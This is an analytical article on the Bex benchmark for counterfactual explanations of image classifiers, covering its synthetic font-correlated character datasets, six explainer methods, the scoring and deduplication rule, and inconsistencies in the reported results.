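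A predictor that uses only one of the correlated fonts is much less accurate, because most images don't have that font. Suppose k fonts are correlated, half with each label. If the predictor outputs the font's label for images with that font and the other label for all other images, its accuracy is 1/2 + c/k.

| Correlated fonts | Level | Accuracy using all fonts | Accuracy using one correlated font |
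|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 97.5% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 97.5% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 75.0% | 55.0% |

Increasing the number of fonts from 6 to 10 does not change the total information in the font but spreads it over more fonts, so the classifier sees each one less often.

The figures depend on how often the correlated fonts appear. If every font were equally common and the level applied only to images with a correlated font, 6 fonts would cover an eighth of the data. Even at the higher level, predicting from the font alone would then be about 56% accurate with 6 fonts and 60% with 10.

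### Why the character is noisy

Without noise, a classifier that read every character perfectly would have no use for the font. Velázquez Dorta therefore adds 5% noise to the character, "to encourage classifiers to also rely on the font". If the noise replaces the character with a random one, the new character has the right label half the time. The character then agrees with the label in 97.5% of images and disagrees in 2.5%, which makes it evidence for the label at odds of 39 to 1.

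Suppose there are six correlated fonts, three for each label, and the images outside the share c draw at random from all 48 fonts. At level 0.95, an image has a font tied to its own label with probability 0.953 and one tied to the other label with probability 0.003. A correlated font therefore favors its label by about 305 to 1, which makes it much stronger evidence than the character. At level 0.5, the probabilities are 0.531 and 0.031, so the odds are 17 to 1 and the font is weaker evidence than the character. With ten correlated fonts, the odds are about 183 to 1 at level 0.95 and 11 to 1 at level 0.5.

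At the higher level, a classifier that made the best use of its training data would follow the font whenever font and character disagreed. Relying on the font is then the correct inference from a misleading dataset, and calling it a defect is a judgement about how the classifier will be used. Velázquez Dorta allows for this when he writes that correlated attributes may predict the label better than the causal ones but lead to unreliable predictions. At the lower level, the same ideal classifier would follow the character, and changing only the font would never change its prediction.

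The lower-level conclusion is fragile. If the images outside the share c used only the uncorrelated fonts, a correlated font would never appear with the wrong label, and an ideal classifier would follow the font at both levels. Real classifiers also misread characters. At odds of 17 to 1, the font is stronger evidence than any character that the classifier reads correctly less than about 94% of the time.

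### Whether the classifier learned the correlation

An explainer can find the planted correlation only if the classifier learned it. The thesis chapter treats the classifier as a function from pictures to labels and doesn't describe its architecture or training. The team has released the trained weights with the datasets, so other researchers can explain the same classifiers.

The Synbols experiments give some idea of what a network would learn from such images. When Lacoste and colleagues tested the 12-layer network on characters in fonts missing from its training data, its accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.6%. Recognising fonts was harder. On a dataset with 1,120 fonts and less variation in scale and rotation, their best network identified the font 68.4% of the time, and only 35.4% of the time on characters it had not seen in training. They suspect that many of the networks memorised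 pairs of characters and fonts. A Bex classifier should have a much easier task, with only 48 fonts to tell apart, but it may also learn what a font looks like on some letters and not on others. It could then use the planted correlation for only part of the alphabet.

The closest thing to a check in Velázquez Dorta's chapter is the oracle explainer, Informed Search. It is given the attribute that is correlated with the label, here the font, and changes only that. The share of its changes that altered the classifier's prediction therefore measures how much the classifier responds to the font.

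| Correlated fonts | Level 0.5 | Level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.6% | 77.0% |
| 10 | 35.3% | 71.2% |

The shares nearly double from the lower level to the higher one, which is hard to explain unless the classifiers learned the correlation. The shares are slightly lower with ten fonts than with six. Velázquez Dorta attributes this kind of effect to the classifier relying more on the character when it has more fonts to identify. Another possible explanation is that the same number of images is split among ten fonts instead of six.

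DiVE, which is given no information about which attribute is correlated, provides some independent support. It changed almost only the font, especially at the higher level. With six fonts, it changed the classifier's prediction in 25.0% of cases at level 0.5 and 36.6% at level 0.95.

How convincing the lower-level results are depends on the missing details of the classifier. Changing the font can change the answer just because the classifier misreads the letter in one of the two fonts. This would happen in at most about one case in ten for a network that reads 95% of characters correctly. But one of the small convolutional networks in the Synbols experiments read only about 70% correctly. If half of its mistakes gave the wrong label and mistakes in different fonts were unrelated, its answer would change in about a quarter of cases without any planted correlation. Shares of 35% and 41% are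 higher than that, but the planted correlation need not account for most of those changes, whereas it must account for most of the changes at 71% and 77%.

Another column in the same table conflicts with the share of changed answers. For Informed Search with six fonts, it gives the share of successful counterfactuals as 67.5% at level 0.5 and 62.3% at level 0.95. This explainer never alters the character, so its counterfactuals can succeed only by changing the classifier's answer, and successes can't outnumber changed answers. Yet 67.5% is well above the 40.6% of answers that changed. The two columns must count different things or use different sets of images, and the chapter doesn't explain the difference. The share of successes also falls slightly as the level rises, so only the changed answers support the claim that the classifiers learned the fonts.

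The generator can draw any combination of values, so a direct test would be simple. The experimenter would draw characters with label 1 once in fonts tied to label 1 and once in fonts tied to label 0, then compare the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. A classifier that used only the character would be about equally accurate on both, while one that mostly followed the font would fall below 50% on the second. Training another classifier on data with randomly assigned fonts would show how many answers change through misreading alone. Rodríguez and colleagues made a similar comparison between smile classifiers trained with and without a planted gender bias. Velázquez Dorta's chapter reports neither test.

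## The shared latent space and what it makes equal

An explainer that searches a latent space needs a generator, and most published explainers come with their own. *Text to Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) adapts an existing text-to-image model and lists this as one advantage of its method, because earlier methods require training a generative model from scratch. Comparing two of those earlier methods means comparing both their searches and their generators. If one explainer scores higher, its search may be better, or its generator may just produce cleaner images.

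A comparison of six explainers as published tests each search procedure only with its own generator, which covers six of the 36 possible pairings. Those six scores can't separate the effect of the search from that of the generator. Rodríguez and colleagues tested one of the other pairings when they ran xGEM with DiVE's type of autoencoder, which closed most of the gap between the two methods on the attribute Young.

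Velazquez and colleagues ran six searches on one generator, which filled a whole column. Väth and colleagues describe a different problem, that evaluation procedures vary widely and often consist of inspecting a few examples by eye. Agreeing on a procedure would fix that problem, but each explainer would still have its own generator.

### What an explainer receives and returns

Velázquez Dorta writes an explainer as a function e:

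{z′₁, …, z′ₙ} = e(z, ĥ, g), where ĥ(z) = f̂(g(z))

Here f̂ is the trained classifier, and ĥ takes a code z, generates an image from it with the generator g, and returns the classifier's output for that image. The explainer outputs a set of n changed codes.

In the released software, this becomes a single function that handles a batch of pictures. It takes the latent codes, the classifier's raw scores for the pictures, the pictures themselves, the classifier and the generator, and returns n new codes for each picture. Anyone can enter a new explainer by writing only this function, and even one that adds the same random number to every latent value would be a valid entry.

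The inputs include the whole classifier, so an explainer can query it without limit and compute gradients through it. They don't include the true label, the causal attribute or the list of planted fonts, which only the oracle explainer can access.

With this arrangement, the explainers don't have to train a generator or find the code of the original picture, both of which they would have to do in practice. Finding the code introduces error, because an encoder usually finds one whose redrawn picture differs a little from the original. The classifier may then give the redrawn picture a different label before the search begins. In Bex the generator drew the original from its code, so g(z) is exactly x.

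### Are the codes the true attributes?

The attribute values are known, although the generator that draws images from them is learned. DiVE's own autoencoder has to discover its latent values without labels, and Velázquez Dorta notes that such methods are not guaranteed to find the true factors of variation unless they make strong assumptions. For Bex, the team trained an encoder to predict the attribute values that Synbols records, and the generator draws from those same values, so the directions in the shared space correspond to the seven attributes.

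Velázquez Dorta's chapter doesn't specify how Bex turns 48 characters and 48 fonts into numbers, and the choice affects every search. If the font were a single number between 0 and 1, neighbouring fonts on the list would be 1/47, or about 0.02, apart, while the first and last would be 1 apart. A search designed to keep changes small would then mostly try neighbouring fonts. If each font instead had its own on/off value, every switch between fonts would be a total change of 2. But an explainer that alters one value at a time could then only blend two fonts, not replace one with the other. A third option is a short learned code that puts similar-looking fonts close together.

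Using true attributes makes an explainer's changes easy to read, since no second network is needed to tell whether it altered the font. It also makes the explainer's task easier than it would be on photographs. Velázquez Dorta accepts this and infers only that an explainer that can't produce useful and diverse explanations on such simple data is very unlikely to do so on real data. That inference is reasonable for a search procedure that runs in Bex as its designers intended, but weaker for an explainer that could only be run there without part of its method.

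### How the six explainers search

Velázquez Dorta classifies the six methods by whether they follow gradients, whether they compare images as well as latent codes while searching, and whether they select which attributes to change.

| Explainer | Follows gradients | Compares pictures | Selects attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-CF | Yes | No | No |
| DiCE | Yes | No | No |
| xGEM | Yes | Yes | No |
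| DiVE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Growing Spheres | No | No | Yes |
| StylEx | No | No | Yes |

**Latent-CF** is the simplest method. It follows the gradient of ĥ towards the other label and stops when the classifier's confidence in that label passes a threshold. The search doesn't penalise distance, so the change stays small only because the search stops early. Every latent value that influences the prediction moves a little. Velázquez Dorta found that Latent-CF slightly modified all the attributes and that its counterfactuals resembled adversarial attacks. The generator keeps the picture looking like a letter, but a reader who sees font, tilt and position all change slightly together still can't tell which changes mattered.

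**DiCE** searches for several counterfactuals together by minimising

hinge(ĥ(z′), y) + λ₁ d(z, z′) + λ₂ D(z′₁, …, z′ₙ)

The first term pushes the classifier's prediction towards the target label y. It drops to zero once the score for y leads by a set margin, so it stops pushing the example further. The second keeps each counterfactual close to the original. The third falls as the counterfactuals move apart. It takes its name from determinantal point processes, a family of probability models in which the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities measures variety. For two counterfactuals with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they have little in common.

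Velázquez Dorta describes **xGEM** as DiCE without the diversity term. This Bex version has a distance penalty, but Rodríguez and colleagues describe xGEM as producing a single explanation with no constraint to stay similar to the input. Velázquez Dorta also classifies xGEM, but not DiCE, as comparing images, so the two methods may also measure distance differently. The Bex result for xGEM is best read as a result for this version of the method.

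**DiVE** adds to its loss for a single counterfactual a penalty on explanations whose changes point along the same line. If δᵢ and δⱼ are the changes that two explanations make to the code, the penalty in the 2021 paper is

√( Σ cos²(δᵢ, δⱼ) ), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

If two explanations change only the rotation, one by 10 degrees and the other by 40, DiCE gives some credit for the distance between them, but DiVE applies the maximum penalty because they point in the same direction. DiVE also applies the maximum penalty when one explanation tilts the letter left and the other tilts it right, because it squares the cosine, while DiCE treats these two as even further apart.

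What distinguishes DiVE most is its attempt to avoid trivial counterfactuals. It estimates how strongly each latent value influences the classifier, using a quantity called Fisher information. If the classifier gives one of two labels the probability p, the influence of latent value zⱼ is the average over many pictures of

(∂p/∂zⱼ)² / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is large when a small change in zⱼ moves the probability a lot. Rodríguez and colleagues reason that the most influential values probably belong to the property being classified, so DiVE holds them fixed and searches the others. This is a form of attribute selection, despite the "No" in the table. Their most elaborate version also groups latent values that act together and gives each explanation its own group, which makes the penalty on similar explanations unnecessary. Velázquez Dorta describes the Bex version only as masking the most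 influential values.

If the classifier in Bex relies more on the font than on the character, the mask might cover the font and hide the bias that the explainer is supposed to find. But DiVE changed almost nothing except the font, so the mask presumably covered the character. This is probably because Fisher information measures sensitivity to small changes. About half of all changes of character alter the correct label, while most of the 48 fonts are unrelated to it.

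**Growing Spheres** needs no gradients. It looks for the closest code with a different label, called an enemy, by finding the smallest sphere around z that contains one. It then undoes the smaller changes so that as few values as possible differ from z.

A search like this, which tests sample points at growing distances, gets harder as codes get longer. A random step of length 1 in a space of d dimensions typically moves each value by about 1/√d. That is 0.38 for a code of seven numbers and 0.09 for one of 128, the length of DiVE's code for faces. The random step would have to be more than four times as long in the larger space to change one attribute by the same amount. If the Bex codes are short, the shared space suits Growing Spheres much better than the latent space of a typical photograph generator would.

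**StylEx** was published as a complete system in *Explaining in Style* (2021), and Bex uses only its search, an algorithm called AttFind. In the original, AttFind starts with a set of pictures that the classifier does not label y and proceeds as follows:

1. Change each latent value of each picture in both directions, and record how much the classifier's score for y rises or falls.
2. Average these effects over the pictures, and discard any latent value that raises the average score in both directions.
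3. Select the value and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Remove the pictures for which this one change had a large effect, since it is enough to explain them.
5. Repeat with the remaining pictures until none are left or the list has the desired length.

To explain a particular picture, StylEx tries the changes on the list and shows those with the greatest effect on that picture. If no single change flips the label, it can add changes one by one until the label flips.

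The second step makes sense for a property like the size of a cat's pupils, where larger pupils make "cat" less likely and smaller ones make it more likely. Bex characters have no such order. If a picture has label 0, about half the other characters have label 1, whichever way the search moves. Both directions would then tend to raise the score for label 1, and AttFind would discard the character. The same could happen to the font. But Velázquez Dorta reports that StylEx changed the character considerably, so either the Bex version relaxes this rule or the coding of the characters happens to favour one direction. He describes the method in one line as a search for the direction that most changes the classifier's output for a sample, which fits the first possibility.

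### What stays unequal

All six explainers use the same images, classifier and generator, and return changed latent codes in the same format. The whole benchmark runs in PyTorch, so the team didn't have to retrain the classifier in another library for any explainer. Differences in the results must therefore come from the search procedures or from how the team set them up and ran them.

Setting up the explainers involves many choices. DiCE needs two weights and a margin, Latent-CF a confidence threshold, and StylEx a step size. Velázquez Dorta's chapter doesn't describe how the team chose these values or whether each method got the same amount of tuning. Tuning is especially important because Bex accepts a counterfactual only if its total change is within a radius r, and r isn't among the explainer's five inputs. An explainer that regularly exceeds r by a little could fail because of one badly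 chosen setting. Three of the researchers behind Bex had also developed DiVE and presumably knew its settings better than those of the other five methods.

The number of explanations, which is part of each explainer's configuration, also matters. If each explanation independently has a 10% chance of finding something useful, at least one of ten will do so about 65% of the time. A careful comparison would give every explainer the same number of explanations, or show how the results change as that number grows.

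The benchmark also doesn't account for computing time. The interface sets no limit on queries to the classifier, and Velázquez Dorta acknowledges that the score measures neither speed nor fragility. AttFind tests two directions for every latent value of every picture, which takes little computation for a code of seven numbers but a lot for one with thousands. Gradient methods get information about all the latent values from one backward pass through the networks.

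All the explainers have access to the classifier's gradients, but two don't use them. The comparison is fair if the user owns the classifier. A company auditing a classifier that it can reach only through an online service couldn't run the gradient-based searches without approximating the gradients, however well they did in Bex. StylEx's "No" in the gradient column applies only to AttFind, the part that Bex runs, which needs only the classifier's outputs. Training the full system's generator involves a loss that passes through the classifier.

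### Search procedures or whole systems

Velázquez Dorta's first reason for considering Bex fairer than earlier evaluations is that the methods share a latent space. Supporters of StylEx can reasonably object, because much of what distinguishes StylEx is the space it searches.

*Explaining in Style* uses the classifier to train the generator in two ways. The generator receives the classifier's output for a picture as an extra input, and a loss penalises it when the classifier's output for the redrawn picture differs from that for the original. Without this, a generator trained on retinal scans might draw convincing scans that lack the small signs of disease the classifier responds to, and no search could find them. The paper calls this part of the training crucial where a classification depends on fine details. Bex keeps AttFind but omits this part of the training.

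Supporters of DiVE could also object, since DiVE owes much of its lead over xGEM to an autoencoder that separates the factors of variation. The shared space removes this advantage by giving all six methods separated factors, in a cleaner form than DiVE could have learned.

StylEx loses less by using a shared generator in Bex than it would on retinal scans. Every difference between two Bex pictures comes from their codes, so the shared generator leaves out no detail that the classifier could have learned from. But the codes may be too coarse. A generator trained with the classifier might develop a latent value for serifs alone, and StylEx could then give a more precise explanation than the change of font that Bex permits.

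The best defence of Bex is that it compares search procedures rather than whole systems. Velázquez Dorta comes close to saying this when he explains that finding a useful latent space is a hard problem under active research, and that he provides one to allow a better comparison. On this reading, leaving out StylEx's generator is fair because the search procedures are compared in the same latent space.

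A ranking of searches and a ranking of whole systems are useful to different people. A hospital that already has a good generator of retinal scans needs a ranking of searches to choose which one to run on it. A researcher who has devised a new diversity penalty needs the same ranking to find out whether the penalty itself helps. Someone who plans to use a published explainer as it comes needs a ranking of whole systems, because a good search is of little use to them if its generator produces poor images. But developers can't tell from that ranking which component to improve. In StylEx's own user study, for example, participants recognised its attributes for a cat-or-dog classifier 93% of the time, against 65% for attributes that an older selection method found in an ordinary generator. Both the generator and the selection method differed, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

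Velázquez Dorta cautiously suggests that the results could indicate little improvement in counterfactual explainers in recent years. At most, the results support that claim about the searches, not about the explainers as a whole, because some of the main advances in DiVE and StylEx were in the generators that Bex replaced.

Even a ranking of searches may depend on the space in which they run. Suppose a generator mixes two attributes, font a (treated here as continuous) and tilt b, so that its latent values are u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. AttFind changes one latent value at a time. Increasing u by 1 changes both font and tilt by 0.71, so AttFind can no longer isolate the font. A penalty on the sum of absolute changes, like DiVE's, also works less well, because changing the font alone by 1 incurs a penalty of 1 in the Bex space and 1.41 in the mixed one. The first stage of Growing Spheres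 would be unaffected, because rotating the space doesn't alter straight-line distances. The Bex space thus favours searches that rely on separate attributes, and a hospital whose generator mixes attributes might find that a different search performs best.

Bex could test for this while keeping the attributes exactly known. The experimenter would choose a rotation R, give the explainers the codes Rz and a generator that undoes the rotation before drawing, then rotate the returned codes back before scoring them. If the ranking stayed the same under several rotations, it would be a safer guide for people whose generators mix attributes. A track for whole systems would take more work. Each explainer would train its own generator on the Bex pictures and return pictures instead of codes, and the team's existing trained encoder could read off the attributes. Scoring would then depend on a trained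 network again, but the experimenter could at least measure its error rate on pictures with known attributes.

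## The reference causal classifier, the score and the results

When an explainer redraws an A in a plain font and the trained classifier switches to "B", a person can see that the letter is still an A. Bex uses a reference classifier to make this judgement. It takes the attribute values used to generate an image and returns the true label. An explainer gets credit for a change that alters the output of one classifier but not the other.

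Velázquez Dorta defines the reference classifier, here written h, for any generative process in which some attributes determine the label:

h(z) = the label y that maximises p(y | causal attributes in z)

In Bex, the reference causal classifier is the labelling rule, h(z) = character mod 2. It needs no training, so it avoids the errors of the second network that Rodríguez and colleagues used to judge changed faces.

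### Ambiguous letters

The reference classifier takes the code as input, while the trained classifier takes only the picture. This matters when an upside-down "n" and an upright "u" look identical but have different labels, because a classifier that works from pictures must give both the same label. If it labels them "n", it gets every image wrong in a dataset of upright "u"s, and if it labels them "u", it gets every image wrong in a dataset of upside-down "n"s. Velázquez Dorta states the general result that if two codes with different true labels produce the same picture, then every deterministic picture classifier has zero accuracy on some distribution of codes.

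The best that a picture classifier can do is weigh the possible codes by their probability:

f(x) = Σ p(z | x) h(z), summed over all codes z, where p(z | x) ∝ p(z) p(x | z)

With labels 0 and 1, f(x) is the probability of label 1. If upright "u"s are nine times as common as upside-down "n"s, answering "u" for a picture that could be either is right 90% of the time, but the other answer may be better in a dataset with different proportions. Velázquez Dorta concludes that an optimal classifier is often ill-defined for images. Some disagreements between the two classifiers in Bex may therefore come from ambiguous pictures rather than a flaw in the trained classifier, though his chapter gives no estimate of how many.

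Blended letters cause a similar difficulty. The rule "character mod 2" applies only to whole characters, so the benchmark needs a cutoff somewhere between "e" and "é", and the position of that cutoff determines whether the true label has changed.

### Four possible outcomes

The comparison looks at whether each classifier's answer changes between the original code z and the changed code z′. There are four possibilities.

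| Trained classifier's answer | Reference classifier's answer | Name | Counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | Non-causal flip | Yes |
| Stays the same | Changes | Causal flip | Yes |
| Changes | Changes | Trivial counterfactual | No |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | None | No |

Velázquez Dorta uses a dog classifier to illustrate the two kinds of success, either of which a developer would want to know about. A non-causal flip occurs when a new background changes the classifier's output, and a causal flip occurs when someone removes the dog from the picture but the output is still "dog".

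Before Bex, the original work on DiCE and xGEM counted every change in the trained classifier's answer, including trivial ones, while Rodríguez and colleagues counted only non-causal flips. Bex added causal flips. Finding them requires the true label of an image that no annotator has seen, which is why Velázquez Dorta links them to synthetic data.

With two labels, exactly one classifier's answer changes whenever the two switch between agreement and disagreement. A change that corrects a mistake therefore counts as much as one that causes a mistake. This seems right, because if the classifier misclassifies an A in a plain font but gets it right when serifs are added, the developer learns about the effect of the font, just as they would if the serifs had caused the mistake.

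The name "non-causal flip" can mislead, however. If "a" and "c" both have odd numbers, they have the same true label. When an explainer turns "a" into "c" and the trained classifier's prediction changes, Bex records a non-causal flip, even though the explainer changed only the causal attribute. The flip shows a real error, since the classifier misclassified one of the two letters, but the planted fonts did not cause it. A large number of non-causal flips therefore does not prove that an explainer found the planted correlation.

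### From successes to a score

A success must also be close to the original, because a person has to be able to relate the two pictures. Velázquez Dorta requires

‖z − z′‖₁ ≤ r

so the absolute changes to the latent values may add up to at most r. The successful counterfactuals for a picture, written SCE(z), are all the non-causal and causal flips that meet this condition. The score is

S# = |SCE⊥(z)|

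where SCE⊥(z) is what remains of the explainer's successes after a procedure removes the repeats, and the vertical bars mean the number of members. Bex averages this number over the dataset.

The procedure compares the directions of the changes, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The steps are:

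1. Subtract the original code from each successful code to get the change δ = z′ − z.
2. Sort the changes by size, ‖δ‖₁, and keep the smallest.
3. Take the next change and compute its cosine with every change kept so far.
4. Keep it if every cosine is between −τ and τ, or if some cosine is within τ of −1.
5. Go back to step 3 until no changes are left.

Opposite changes count separately because they can reveal different things. If darker hair and lighter hair both change a gender classifier's prediction, Velázquez Dorta regards them as two useful explanations. In his view, a third that changes the hair colour again and also removes some clouds adds nothing. His chapter gives no values for the radius r or the threshold τ.

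### An illustration with three attributes

The following classifier is invented and much simpler than the one in Bex. Each letter has a shape c, a slant s and a size b, and the trained classifier computes

2c + 1.5s + 0.1b

The reference classifier uses only the sign of c, answering "A" if c is positive and "B" if it is negative. The original letter has c = 0.3, s = 0.2 and b = 0.5, and an explainer returns four changed versions of it.

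| Change | Trained score | Trained answer | Reference answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | A | A | Original |
| c to −0.3 | −0.25 | B | B | Trivial |
| s to −0.6 | −0.25 | B | A | Exposes reliance on slant |
| b to −0.5 | 0.85 | A | A | No effect |
| s to −0.8 | −0.55 | B | A | Repeats the slant finding |

The four changes have sizes 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, so all are within the radius r = 1. Three of them change the answer, but one of those is a trivial counterfactual and another is a repeat, so the explainer scores 1. If the explainer added ten more letters with slants between −0.5 and −0.8, the number of changed answers would rise to 13 and the score would stay at 1.

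A smaller change of shape, setting c to −0.1, gives a trained score of 0.15, so the trained classifier still answers "A" while the reference answers "B". This causal flip is perpendicular to the change of slant, so it earns a point and raises the score to 2. Slant and size together contribute 0.35 to the trained score, so the trained classifier switches to "B" only when c falls below −0.175. Values of c between −0.175 and 0 earn a point, and values below −0.175 earn nothing. An explainer that keeps lowering c until the trained classifier changes its answer will therefore go past the region where that classifier is wrong.

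### How robust is the count?

Velázquez Dorta removes repeats because earlier measures of diversity were easy to game. An explainer could make its explanations look diverse by changing the same effective attribute every time and adding random changes to irrelevant ones. He describes his own score as harder to game, and how much harder depends on r and τ.

Suppose a slant change of size a is enough to change the trained answer. The explainer returns it once by itself and once with an irrelevant size change of k. The cosine between the two is a/√(a² + k²), which falls below τ when

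k > a√(1/τ² − 1)

With τ = 0.5, k must exceed 1.73a, and the padded change totals about 2.7a. With τ = 0.1, it totals about 11a. If the radius allows a change that large, the second version counts as a new finding. A strict threshold and a tight radius prevent this, but too tight a radius also rejects legitimate explanations.

The order in which the procedure considers changes can produce the opposite error. Suppose one successful change moves font and rotation by 0.4 each (treating font as a single number), another moves only font by 1, and a third moves only rotation by 1. The procedure keeps the mixed change because it is the smallest. The mixed change has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, so with any lower threshold the procedure rejects both and the score is 1. Without the mixed change, the score would be 2. This error is more likely when an explainer spreads its changes over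 many attributes.

The chapter's text also differs from its pseudocode. In the text, a new explanation must be perpendicular or opposite to all those already in the set. The pseudocode, which the steps above follow, accepts it if it is opposite to any one of them. Once the set contains a left tilt and a right tilt, a second left tilt is accepted because it is opposite to the right tilt. An explainer that found one such pair could raise its score by repeating it.

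### What the explainers scored

The table gives the average score in each of the four settings. Informed Search is the oracle explainer, which changes only the font. (Velázquez Dorta also calls the reference classifier an oracle, but the two have different jobs.)

| Explainer | 6 fonts, level 0.5 | 6 fonts, level 0.95 | 10 fonts, level 0.5 | 10 fonts, level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Search | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3.63 |
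| DiCE | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| xGEM | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| StylEx | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| DiVE | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Latent-CF | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

These are averages over three runs. The standard deviations are between 0.2 and 0.4 for Informed Search and at most 0.02 for the others. A score below 1 means that Latent-CF found nothing for some pictures, at least 7% in its best setting and 19% in its worst.

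Velázquez Dorta mainly concludes that diversity is hard to achieve, because the explainers don't consistently find more than one attribute that alters the classifier's behaviour. He also varied the number of correlated fonts from 4 to 10 and the correlation level from 0.10 to 0.95, and only the oracle's score changed.

The oracle, Informed Search, outscores the other explainers even though it changes only one attribute, the font. Its score is between 2.4 and 3.6, and the extra points must come from different switches of font, because the score counts directions in the latent space rather than named attributes. "More than one attribute" is therefore a poor description of the gap. An explainer that scores 1 may also have identified the font, but found one revealing switch where the oracle found three.

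The chapter leaves out details that determine whether two font switches should count for two points. If the code stored the font as a single number, all the oracle's changes would point in the same or opposite directions, and the rule in the text would cap its score at 2. If each font had its own on/off value, two switches away from the same font would have a cosine of 0.5 and would count separately only if τ were larger than that. So the oracle's scores come from a richer code for fonts, a high threshold, or the loophole in the pseudocode.

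Informed Search isn't an upper limit either. It never changes the character, so it finds no causal flips, and an explainer that explored both fonts and characters well could beat it. But its results show that scores well above 1 are possible on these datasets.

### Many changed answers, few distinct findings

A ranking by changed answers looks quite different. The next table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that changed the trained classifier's answer.

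| Explainer | 6 fonts, level 0.5 | 6 fonts, level 0.95 | 10 fonts, level 0.5 | 10 fonts, level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Search | 40.6 | 77.0 | 35.3 | 71.2 |
| DiCE | 32.9 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| xGEM | 70.6 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| StylEx | 23.7 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 23.0 |
| DiVE | 25.0 | 36.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| Growing Spheres | 36.1 | 34.9 | 37.4 | 36.4 |
| Latent-CF | 21.0 | 24.2 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

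xGEM beats the oracle in three of the four settings and nearly matches it in the other, yet its score for distinct findings is less than half the oracle's everywhere. Velázquez Dorta takes this as evidence that explainers can game the older measure by producing redundant explanations. xGEM had no need to game anything, since its Bex version has no term that would push its explanations apart.

DiCE has a diversity term. It changed the classifier's answer less than half as often as xGEM, and the two methods' scores never differ by more than 0.03. At the settings used in Bex, the diversity term seems to have made DiCE less effective at changing answers without helping it find more distinct explanations per picture.

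Velázquez Dorta predicted that a stronger correlation would help explainers that follow gradients, and the same table partly tests this. The stronger correlation helped DiVE and xGEM change the classifier's answer, and helped Latent-CF a little, but it did not help DiCE. These gains did not consistently improve the score.

Part of the reason may be how the explainers distribute their changes. Velázquez Dorta found that most gradient-based methods alter almost every attribute, which raises the chance of one good explanation but makes several distinct ones less likely. The gradient-free methods alter only one or two attributes, often including the character. DiVE mostly changes the font, but not in enough different ways.

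Another reason he gives for the scores not responding to the planted correlation is that explainers exploit bad classifiers. When an explainer changes the character and the trained classifier doesn't detect the change, the result counts as a causal flip. Causal flips made up 26% to 29% of DiCE's successes and 17% to 22% of StylEx's. The share was never above 7% for DiVE and xGEM, and Growing Spheres and Latent-CF had none.

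Some of the causal flips are also questionable in themselves. When an explainer merges two letters into a shape that belongs to no alphabet, the trained classifier has no correct answer to miss. Velázquez Dorta gives examples of merged letters and changed accents but does not report how common each is.

The percentages of successful counterfactuals are less reliable than the other results.

| Explainer | 6 fonts, level 0.5 | 6 fonts, level 0.95 | 10 fonts, level 0.5 | 10 fonts, level 0.95 |
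|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Search | 67.5 | 62.3 | 54.5 | 51.3 |
| DiCE | 55.4 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 39.2 |
| xGEM | 76.7 | 78.3 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| StylEx | 23.1 | 25.8 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| DiVE | 67.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| Growing Spheres | 31.7 | 31.7 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Latent-CF | 21.0 | 24.2 | 22.0 | 23.2 |

DiVE's figures, like the oracle's, are inconsistent with how often it changed the classifier's answer. With six fonts and a level of 0.5, non-causal flips made up 63% of its counterfactuals (93% of the 67.5% that succeeded), but only 25% of the counterfactuals changed the classifier's answer.

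All sixteen success rates for DiCE, DiVE, Growing Spheres and xGEM are multiples of 1/240, as they would be if each came from three runs of 80 items. Velázquez Dorta describes the figures as averages over the entire dataset, but they look like results from a small sample, perhaps one that counted pictures and not individual counterfactuals. The standard deviation of 15.6 points for Growing Spheres in one setting also fits a small sample. He uses this table to recommend xGEM to anyone who wants the most successful counterfactuals, though he warns that many of them are redundant.

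Velazquez and colleagues published Bex in April 2023, and none of its six explainers uses a diffusion model, a generator that makes a picture by removing noise step by step. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues had already used diffusion in 2022 to explain arbitrary classifiers trained on ImageNet, in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. Jeanneret et al. (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, build adversarial attacks through a diffusion model, which removes the speckle. The Bex results don't cover these methods or the later ones that build on them. Adding them would take some work, because their search happens while their own generator draws the picture, and Bex supplies a different generator.

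Kareem and colleagues call Bex a notable exception to the lack of systematic comparisons for image classifiers, but note that it doesn't analyse the full range of decision boundaries. Bex has only two labels, so an explainer always has the same target for a given picture. Bex therefore can't reveal differences like the one between turning a 4 into a 9 and turning a 7 into a 6.

### Who needs a trivial counterfactual?

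By giving trivial counterfactuals no credit, the score takes the side of a developer who is hunting for bias.

*A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists two questions that counterfactuals address: why the model produced an outcome, and what changes could lead to a different one. The developer is asking the first question, but an applicant who has been refused a loan is asking the second. The paper's example of a useful answer for the applicant is to increase income or reduce debt.

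Suppose that income determines whether people repay their loans, and that the lender's model also relies on postcode. Three changes to an application would fare as follows:

- A large pay rise makes the applicant able to repay, and the model approves the loan. Bex would discard this as trivial, but it is the best advice the applicant could get.
- A move to another postcode gets the loan approved and leaves the applicant no better able to repay. Bex would count it as a success, and so would an auditor. For the applicant it may lead to a debt they can't afford.
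- A smaller pay rise makes the applicant able to repay, but the model still refuses. Bex would count this as a causal flip. It is useless as advice on how to get approved, though it might support an appeal.

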